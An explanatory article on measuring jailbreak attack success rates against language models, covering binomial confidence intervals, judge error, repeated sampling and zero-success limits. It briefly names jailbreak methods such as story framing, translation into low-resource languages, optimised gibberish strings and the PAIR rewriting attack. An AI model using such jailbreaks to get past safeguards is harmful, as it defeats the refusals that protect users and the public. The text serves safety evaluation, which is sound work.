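# Confidence intervals for attack success rates: sample sizes, binomial uncertainty and deciding whether a safety regression is real

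## What an attack success rate measures and why it varies

An attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful response from a language model. Developers use it to compare models and to check whether an update has made a model easier to misuse. Because they measure it on a finite number of prompts, it varies a little from test to test even when the model hasn't changed. A rise between two releases may therefore be noise rather than a real loss of safety.

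An attack is an input designed to get a model's help with something its developer meant it to refuse, such as making a phishing site or a poison. Some attacks are bare requests. Others, known as jailbreaks, wrap the request in a science-fiction story, translate it into Zulu, or attach a string of gibberish found by an optimisation program. A tester gathers attacks into a prompt set and sends them all to each version of the model. A judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, marks each response as harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of prompts. Some developers publish the complement, the share of attacks the model withstood, so that higher is better.

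A model version means the weights (the numbers learned in training) together with the system prompt (the standing text placed before every conversation), filters and sampling settings. Changing the prompt, filters or sampling settings can change the attack success rate even when the weights stay the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases from the developer Anthropic, have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair also reports that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.

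The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results with several judges. Requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 under a language model that followed written scoring criteria. When the researchers read a batch of 50 responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which involved no refusal phrase but gave an attacker no help.

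### Eight successes, then sixteen

Suppose a developer tests two versions of its model on the same 200 attack prompts. 8 attacks succeed against the old version, a rate of 4%, and 16 succeed against the new version, a rate of 8%. Does this doubling mean the new version is worse?

The usual starting point is the binomial model, which treats each prompt as an independent trial with the same probability of success, p. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the variance of one trial (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of successes in n trials has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the success rate and divides the variance by n², so the rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and p.

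For the old version, the variance is 0.04 × 0.96 / 200 = 0.000192, and the standard error is 0.0139, or 1.4 percentage points on a rate of 4%. In counts, that is 8 successes with a standard error of 2.8. If the true rate were exactly 4%, repeat tests with fresh prompts of the same kind would give between 3 and 13 successes about 96% of the time, and exactly 8 in about one test out of seven. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so the developer needs 800 prompts to halve it.

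With a true rate of exactly 4%, about 0.7% of tests give 16 or more successes. But the old version's 4% is itself an estimate from the same kind of noisy test, so its true rate may be different. If both versions had a true rate of 6%, a test would give 8 or fewer successes about 15% of the time, and 16 or more about 15% of the time. Getting the low count from the old version and the high count from the new one is less likely than getting either count alone, so the doubling is some evidence of a regression, but much weaker evidence than the 0.7% suggests.

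### What a 95% confidence interval promises

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide for people who test language models, gives the common formula, which is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 8 successes in 200 attempts, the range is roughly 1.3% to 6.7%, though the formula is crude when successes are this rare.

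The 95% means that if the developer repeatedly drew a new set of 200 prompts and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The developer cannot tell whether any particular interval contains it. If the test is repeated, the second measured rate lands inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because the second test is noisy too and the gap between the two rates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as that of either rate alone.

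The interval's stated coverage also depends on the binomial assumptions. If the 200 prompts are 20 attacks in ten wordings each, successes cluster by attack, and an interval that ignores this clustering is too narrow.

### Three meanings of "worse"

The developer could be asking whether these exact 200 prompts now succeed more often, whether the wider population of similar prompts does, or whether the system people actually use has become more dangerous. Each question needs a different interval, and results from the prompt set alone are not enough to calculate the one for the third.

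*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the population of all potential items similar to those. It covers 22 language models answering questions with right answers, but the distinction also applies to attacks. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which items were included in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report* (2026), notes. The summary adds that the simple standard error, as computed above for 8 of 200, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for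 benchmark accuracy.

We can see why it is too large by giving each prompt its own probability of success. The variance of the measured rate is then the sum of two parts, one from differences between prompts and one from variation in the model's responses to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Each of the three imaginary prompt sets below gives 8 successes out of 200 on average when every prompt gets one response.

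| Make-up of the 200 prompts | Standard error for this exact set | Standard error for the population | Prompts that succeed at least once in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 always succeed, 192 never do | 0 | 1.4 points | 4% |
| 16 succeed half the time, 184 never do | 1.0 point | 1.4 points | 8% |
| All 200 succeed 4% of the time | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 34% |

If each prompt either always succeeded or always failed, a rise from 8 to 16 successes would be a fact about this set of prompts and would need no interval. The change in the population would still be uncertain, because a different 200 prompts might have shown a smaller rise or none.

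A model's response to the same prompt can vary from one run to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of modest size, 20 times each, at different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). An automated judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five seeds. Larsen attributes these changes to inconsistency in the judge and, probably, to rounding in the hardware. Sampling one response per prompt therefore leaves uncertainty about the attack success rate even for a fixed set of prompts.

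Wang thinks that considering prediction noise alone is rarely appropriate, because testers usually care about an underlying ability rather than particular questions. The case for it is stronger with attacks, since a company that has patched 200 known jailbreaks has good reason to check whether any of them work again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company runs regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A good result on such a test is evidence about those jailbreaks but only weak evidence about new ones.

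Judge error affects the measured rate whichever of the three questions the developer is asking. Some of this error is random. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, and a judge that marks each borderline response as harmful half the time. The same ten responses can then score anywhere from 70% to 100%. Repeated judging reveals this random error, but consistent bias is harder to notice. If a judge catches every real success but also marks one in twenty harmless responses as harmful, a true rate of 4% becomes a measured rate of about 9%. Adding prompts makes the measured rate more precise but does not correct the bias.

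### One response or several

The discussion so far has assumed one response per prompt, which gives the one-shot rate, but attackers can try again. The any-of-k rate is the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts. If a prompt has probability p of success on each independent attempt, it fails all k times with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, even though the chance on each attempt is still 1%.

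The one-shot rate alone does not determine the any-of-k rate. All three prompt sets in the table have a one-shot rate of 4%, but their any-of-10 rates range from 4% to 34%, depending on whether the risk is concentrated in a few prompts or spread across many. An update could therefore leave the one-shot rate unchanged and still make the model easier to break for an attacker who tries repeatedly.

An attack success rate can rise sharply with the number of responses sampled per request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small open model. Their language-model judge counted none of the requests as successes with one response each, but half with 100 responses each. The 50% is probably too high, because some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, and more responses give the judge more chances to err.

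Confusing the per-attempt rate with the any-of-k rate makes comparisons misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 responses per prompt in which to find a success, and the second had one. At 392 attempts, a prompt with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. A developer comparing two versions can make the same error by changing k between tests without saying so. Published figures use both kinds of rate. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with a successful defence only if the model avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, so the defence rate is one minus the any-of-k attack success rate, with k equal to n.

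### Prompt sets and real attackers

The population interval assumes that the 200 prompts are a random sample from the population the developer cares about. They rarely are, because no list of all attacks exists to sample from, and testers take prompts from public benchmarks, their own red teams (people or programs that look for weaknesses) and whatever worked last time. The interval therefore covers only sampling error and doesn't account for kinds of attack that the set leaves out.

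Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers first write down the population as a distribution over the harmful goals they want to measure, then check whether the prompts fit it. In one published set, ten prompts were meant to represent political uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

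Testers must also choose an attack's settings. For PAIR, an automated method in which one language model rewrites prompts to get past another, these include the template, the number of rounds and the number of parallel searches. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that different variants of an attack may break different prompts, so all the variants together can break far more prompts than the best single variant. A test with one variant can therefore badly understate how vulnerable a model is, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

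The way a prompt set was built can also bias a comparison between versions. OpenAI built one fixed set by having attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its past models, so it expected those models to do worse on the set than GPT-6 Astra. In the 200-prompt example, a set built by attacking the old version would make the new one look better by comparison. A set of attacks that the developer had already patched in the old version would have the opposite effect, and could produce a rise from 8 to 16 without a general loss of safety.

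Whether the deployed system has become more dangerous also depends on how often people try each kind of attack, what the filters around the model catch, and how much harm a successful attack does. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in production, and warns that earlier models' scores on the fixed set do not represent performance on real traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to real use. The company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted violations of its content rules. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The conversations are roughly a random sample of ordinary text use, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecast is also for the model's output before any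 filter. Finally, the method measures violations in ordinary use, where attacks may be too rare to appear in the sample. If a determined attacker turns up once in a million conversations, a sample of a hundred thousand will probably contain none.

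## Computing an interval for one attack success rate

The usual formulas for a confidence interval on an attack success rate give similar results when attacks succeed about half the time, but their results differ more when successes are rare, as they are for a well-defended model. All four methods described here assume that the prompts are independent draws with one response each, so the intervals need to be wider when prompts are related or have repeated responses.

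### The normal approximation

Miller's formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is known as the Wald interval. With s successes on n prompts and a measured rate of r = s/n, it is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. We can use this distribution here because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal even when each result is only a 0 or a 1.

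For 8 successes in 200, this gives the earlier range of 1.3% to 6.7%. For 16 in 200, it gives 8% ± 3.8 points, or 4.2% to 11.8%.

The formula is weak because it computes the standard error as if the measured rate were the true rate. With no successes, r and the standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the developer knew for certain that no attack works. With one, two or three successes in 200, the lower limit is negative. Two successes, for example, give an interval of −0.4% to 2.4%. The same problems occur at the other end of the range, where the interval can shrink to a single point at 100% or have an upper limit above 100%.

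Cutting off the negative part of the Wald interval leaves a more serious fault. When a test happens to produce few successes, the interval is centred too low, and its standard error is too small, which makes it too narrow. Suppose the true rate is 4% and a test of 200 prompts gives four successes. The interval then runs from 0.1% to 3.9% and excludes the true rate. Four or fewer successes occur in 9.5% of such tests, and the upper limit is below the true rate in all of them. The interval lies entirely above the true rate in only 0.7% of tests. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate 89.8% of the time, and nearly all its misses make the model look safer than it is.

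### The Wilson interval

The statistician E. B. Wilson published a better method in 1927. His interval contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from p itself, as √(p(1 − p)/n).

The limits are the two values of p for which the distance is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Squaring both sides and writing z for 1.96 gives

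(r − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n,

which rearranges to a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2nr + z²)p + nr² = 0.

For 8 of 200, with z² = 3.84, this is 203.84p² − 19.84p + 0.32 = 0, and its solutions are 2.0% and 7.7%. The general solution is

centre = (s + z²/2)/(n + z²)

half-width = z/(n + z²) × √(nr(1 − r) + z²/4).

In the example, the centre is 9.92/203.84 = 4.9% and the half-width is 2.8 points. For 16 successes out of 200, the centre is 8.8% and the half-width is 3.8 points, so the interval is 5.0% to 12.6%.

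The interval extends 2.0 points below the measured rate of 4% and 3.7 points above it. It is uneven because the standard error grows with the true rate over this range, from 1.0 point at 2.0% to 1.9 points at 7.7%. A result of 4% is therefore compatible with true rates further above it than below.

The interval's centre is also a weighted average of the measured rate and one half, as Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. It is roughly the rate the developer would get by adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the real results. These four additions matter a lot when there are only 10 real results but barely matter when there are 200.

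Wilson limits cannot fall below zero, because the method only tests rates between 0% and 100%. The interval also cannot shrink to zero width. With no successes in 200 attempts, its centre and half-width are both 0.94%, so it runs from 0% to 1.9%.

### Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

Both methods so far rely on the bell curve, but the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a test would give 8 *or more* successes with probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which a test would give 8 *or fewer* with probability 2.5%. For 200 prompts, the interval is 1.7% to 7.7% with 8 successes and 4.6% to 12.7% with 16. The limits have no simple formula, but software can compute them as quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For s successes in n prompts, the lower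 limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(s, n − s + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(s + 1, n − s).

Statisticians often call this interval "exact". Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but usually more than 95%, because the number of successes must be a whole number. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) objects to the name for this reason. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains that the guarantee also holds for each limit separately, so the upper limit falls below the true rate in at most 2.5% of tests. This is useful to a developer who wants to claim that the attack success rate is below some figure.

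A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true rate before the test. The usual choice is a Beta prior, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The probability of 8 successes and 192 failures is proportional to p^8 × (1 − p)^192. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the updated distribution is another Beta, with parameters a + 8 and b + 192. Setting a = b = 1 makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test and gives an updated distribution of Beta(9, 193). The 95% interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, from 2.1% to 7.7%. For 16 successes in 200 attempts, the interval is 5.0% to 12.6%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place.

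A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided the prior is reasonable. People often misread confidence intervals this way. Another common choice of prior, the Jeffreys prior, sets a and b to one half and gives an interval of 1.9% to 7.4% for 8 of 200. With this much data, the two standard priors give similar intervals.

A more informative prior can make the interval misleading. For example, a developer might use the old version's results as the prior for the new one because the versions are similar, but this assumes that the new version behaves like the old one, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Starting from Beta(9, 193) and adding the new version's 16 successes and 184 failures gives an interval of 4.1% to 8.8%, centred near 6%, which is this narrow only because of that assumption.

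### How often each interval captures the true rate

The table compares the four methods. Its last two columns are binomial calculations for a true rate of exactly 4% and 200 prompts.

| Method | 8 of 200 | 16 of 200 | Tests that capture a true rate of 4% | Tests with an upper limit below 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.3% to 6.7% | 4.2% to 11.8% | 89.8% | 9.5% |
| Wilson | 2.0% to 7.7% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
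| Clopper-Pearson | 1.7% to 7.7% | 4.6% to 12.7% | 97.2% | 1.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.1% to 7.7% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 95.6% | 1.2% |

The intervals for the two versions overlap under every method, but the overlap does not show whether the new version is worse. Testing that requires an interval for the difference between the two rates.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the methods over a much wider range of conditions. They simulated evaluations, so they knew the true success rate each time. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 sets. They computed intervals for every set at 100 confidence levels, from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained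 the true rate. Repeating this with five random seeds changed the coverage figures by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so it missed 50% more often than it should. Coverage was even lower with smaller sets.

The bootstrap also fell well short. This popular method resamples the observed results with replacement thousands of times (10,000 in these simulations) and takes the middle 95% of the resampled rates as the interval. If a test has no successes, neither does any resample, so the interval has zero width, as Wald's does. For 8 successes in 200 attempts, the bootstrap gives about 1.5% to 7.0%, which is not much better than Wald.

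The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level even for small sets, while Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. A multiplier larger than 1.96 would not fix the normal approximation, because its intervals were also wider than the recommended ones at any given actual coverage.

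The simulation slightly favored the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution as its prior. The researchers therefore reran it with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for very small sets, but this problem shrank quickly as the sets grew.

For attack success rates, I would expect the 92.5% to be optimistic.

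It averages over true rates from 0% to 100%, but most attack success rates against a well-defended model are near the bottom of that range, where the Wald interval performs worst. At a true rate of 4%, the interval's coverage is 90.6% with 100 prompts and 89.8% with 200, so doubling the number of prompts slightly lowers coverage.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows this kind of erratic behaviour even in large samples. At a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of the total. Their upper limit is roughly 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so at 592 their intervals all miss the true rate.

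The Wilson interval also has a weakness at extremely low rates. With one success, its lower limit is about 0.18/n, or 0.09% for 200 prompts. If the true rate is just below that, only tests with no successes give an interval that contains it, and coverage falls to about 84%. The intervals that miss lie above the true rate, so they overstate the danger, which is the safer mistake for a developer. Brown and colleagues remove most of this drop in coverage by reducing the lower limit when there are one, two or three successes.

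The most recent comparison found the same pattern. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated yes-or-no evaluations with 12 true rates between 2% and 98% and up to 100 items. On average, nominal 95% intervals captured the true rate 82.6% of the time for Wald, 82.5% for the bootstrap, 95.3% for Wilson and 97.6% for Clopper-Pearson. In the worst single condition, coverage fell to 16.6% for Wald and the bootstrap, while Wilson's never went below 90.8%. Coverage can fall this low because Wald and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width when a test has no successes, which happens in about 74% of tests with 15 prompts and a true rate of 2%.

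Wald's undercoverage was less severe when Arawjo drew small samples from models' actual benchmark results. Its average coverage was 90.6%, compared with 95.8% for Wilson. In the simulations, Wilson intervals were only modestly wider than Wald's, by about 15%, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's.

### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller defends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and two of his three examples have 2,500 and 5,000 questions. The same approach also handles partial scores, and he extends it to related questions and to comparisons between models. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

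Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute that the approximation works on large sets. They reply that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse on large sets and much better on small ones, so a tester gains nothing by first working out whether a set is large enough. They deliberately avoid naming a threshold because it would depend on the circumstances.

When successes are rare, the Wald interval can be unreliable even with a large prompt set, because its accuracy depends on the number of successes as well as the number of prompts. With 50 successes in 5,000 prompts, Wald gives 0.72% to 1.28% and Wilson gives 0.76% to 1.32%, a difference few developers would care about. With 5 successes in 5,000, Wald gives 0.01% to 0.19% and Wilson gives 0.04% to 0.23%, so Wald's upper limit is about a fifth lower than Wilson's.

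Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that this rule is unreliable. Even in very large samples with at least 10 of each expected, the worst-case coverage is 90.5% for Wald and 93.8% for Wilson. The evidence favors Bowyer and colleagues' position for attack success rates, which are simple proportions and often close to zero.

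### How width depends on the rate and the number of prompts

The next table gives the width of the 95% Wilson interval, from lower to upper limit, in percentage points. Some entries, such as 1% of 50 prompts, do not correspond to a whole number of successes, but they still show roughly how wide an interval to expect.

| Measured rate | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
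| 1% | 8.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 21.8 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many prompts, as with the standard error. If the old version's rate stayed at 4% on 800 prompts, its interval would shrink from 2.0%–7.7% to 2.8%–5.6%. At very low rates, intervals from small prompt sets narrow a little faster than this as prompts are added, because the imaginary successes and failures in Wilson's formula have less effect when there are more real results.

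Intervals are narrowest at low attack success rates, but they are wide relative to the rates themselves. With 1,000 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has an interval of 46.9% to 53.1%, and the upper limit is only about 1.1 times the lower one. A measured rate of 1% has an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, where the upper limit is more than three times the lower. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) stresses "defining margin of error relative to magnitude of proportion" in its full title.

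A developer who wants to detect a doubling from 1% to 2% should judge the interval's width relative to the rate. A margin of one percentage point is excellent when the rate is 50%, but nearly useless when it is 1%, because the margin is then as large as the rate itself.

### Which interval to use

The Wilson interval is the best default for a single attack success rate. It needs no prior, works well at low rates and has a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell. Monteuuis and colleagues chose it because attack success rates are often close to 0% or 100%, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it for small groups of results with many rates near zero. But the formula does not correct a wrong value of n. Monteuuis and colleagues count five runs of each of 1,000 prompts as 5,000 trials, although runs of the same prompt are not independent.

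Clopper-Pearson is better when a developer must guarantee the stated coverage, such as when promising a customer or regulator that the rate is below a certain limit. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is as good as Wilson for a single rate, and it suits developers who want to make direct probability statements or plan to build a larger Bayesian model. The Wald interval is fine for a quick estimate when successes and failures both number in the hundreds. For a better estimate by hand, Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti-Coull interval for more than 40 trials. In its simplest form, it adds two successes and two failures to the results and then applies the Wald formula. For 8 successes in 200 trials, the formula uses 10 in 204 and gives an interval of 1.9% to 7.9%.

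The Python library SciPy includes everything needed for the three recommended intervals:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

successes, prompts = 8, 200
test = binomtest(successes, prompts)

intervals = {
    "Wilson": test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson"),
    "Clopper-Pearson": test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact"),
    "Bayesian": beta.interval(0.95, successes + 1, prompts - successes + 1),
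}

for name, (low, high) in intervals.items():
    print(f"{name}: {low:.1%} to {high:.1%}")

# Wilson: 2.0% to 7.7%
# Clopper-Pearson: 1.7% to 7.7%
# Bayesian: 2.1% to 7.7%
```

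## Interpreting zero or very few successful attacks

If none of the 200 attacks in the running example succeeded, the measured rate would be 0%, but the true rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of 0.5%, a test of 200 prompts produces no successes 37% of the time.

### The rule of three

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

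(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

The upper limits are often higher than people expect. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients.

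The table gives the limits for four sizes of prompt set. The largest, 520, is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Clean result | Exact one-sided limit | 3/n | Exact two-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 3.62% |
| 0 of 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% | 1.83% |
| 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% | 1.22% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.71% |

The last column is higher because it comes from the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. The upper limit of that interval is the rate at which a clean result has a 2.5% chance, as Bland explains in *Detecting a single event*. The natural logarithm of 0.025 is −3.69, so the limit is about 3.7/n. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* points out that the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence after a clean result, because the lower limit is then zero and the true rate cannot be below that.

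The one-sided limit suits a developer who only wants to claim that the attack success rate is below some figure. The developer should choose between the one-sided and two-sided limits before the test, because switching to the one-sided limit after seeing zero successes lowers the reported upper limit without any new evidence.

A few successes raise the upper limit quickly. The 3 in 3/n becomes about 4.7 after one success, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. One success in 200 prompts therefore gives a one-sided upper limit of about 2.4%, compared with 1.5% for no successes.

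### How many clean trials a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean trials that support a claimed rate:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Rate below 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 |

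A model that meets the claim can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the claimed maximum of 1%, the chance of 299 clean trials is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 74%. A developer who plans such a test should either expect the true rate to be far below the claimed maximum or run enough prompts to allow for some successful attacks.

### From a rate to a number of harmful responses

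A low attack success rate can still mean many harmful responses when a lot of people use the system. The expected number is the number of messages, times the share that are attacks, times the attack success rate.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, from more than 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users, so the volume is probably higher now. If one message in 100,000 were an attack like those in the prompt set (an invented figure), 2.5 billion daily messages would include 25,000 attacks. A success rate of 1% would then produce 250 harmful responses a day, 0.1% would produce 25, and 0.001% would produce one every four days.

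How often a kind of attack occurs matters as much as how often it succeeds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends treating a benchmark's failure rate as a conditional probability and weighting it by how often that kind of request occurs in real use. A 1% failure rate on a common kind of request leads to far more harm than the same rate on a rare one.

The expected number of harmful responses is also different from the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

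Calculating the expected number of harmful responses requires an average over the possible attack success rates, and that average depends on a prior. The upper limit is the wrong rate to use because it is close to a worst case. After 0 of 520, the limit of 0.57% gives 144 harmful responses a day in the example above. With the uniform prior, the average rate is 1/522, which gives 48 a day, and the Jeffreys prior gives half that. The choice of prior matters much more after zero successes than it did for 8 successes in 200, where the two priors gave similar intervals.

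Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that a prior should draw on existing knowledge. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11% and the average falls to 0.022%.

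That sevenfold fall in the average comes more from the prior than from the patient data. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, 167 patients would still have no reactions 78% of the time. But Winkler and colleagues fitted a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior, which puts more than half of its probability on risks below one in a hundred million. Most of the prior's 0.15% average comes from a roughly 4% chance that the risk is above 1%, and seeing no reactions in 167 patients is enough to make such high risks unlikely. A developer who uses the old version's attack success rate to set a prior for the new one could make the same mistake, so it helps to check what the prior implies about very low rates.

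They are more convincing when they warn that an upper limit is not always the cautious estimate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags none of 300 harmless responses, then flags 5 responses in a test of 520. If the developer uses the 1% upper limit on the judge's false-positive rate, the expected number of false flags is also about 5, and the developer might dismiss five real successes as judge errors.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

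A confidence limit shows which rates a clean result makes implausible. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far the result should shift belief between two particular rates. Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can produce on a fixed testing budget the "evidential ceiling".

Kaur compares an elevated rate, p, with an acceptable rate, rp, where r is a fraction. The examples use r = 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

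likelihood ratio = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n.

The odds of the elevated rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who gave the elevated rate a 50% probability before the test would still give it 44% afterwards.

To find the number of prompts required, the developer picks a target ratio, τ, and solves for n:

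n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)), or about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

When the elevated rate is 1%, 138 prompts with no successful attack halve the odds that the model has that rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. Kaur also gives the figure of 299, which is the rule of three again, because a model with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of showing no successful attacks in 299 prompts.

The developer can set the target, τ, by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, then τ is 0.01. The developer then needs 915 prompts without a successful attack if the elevated rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

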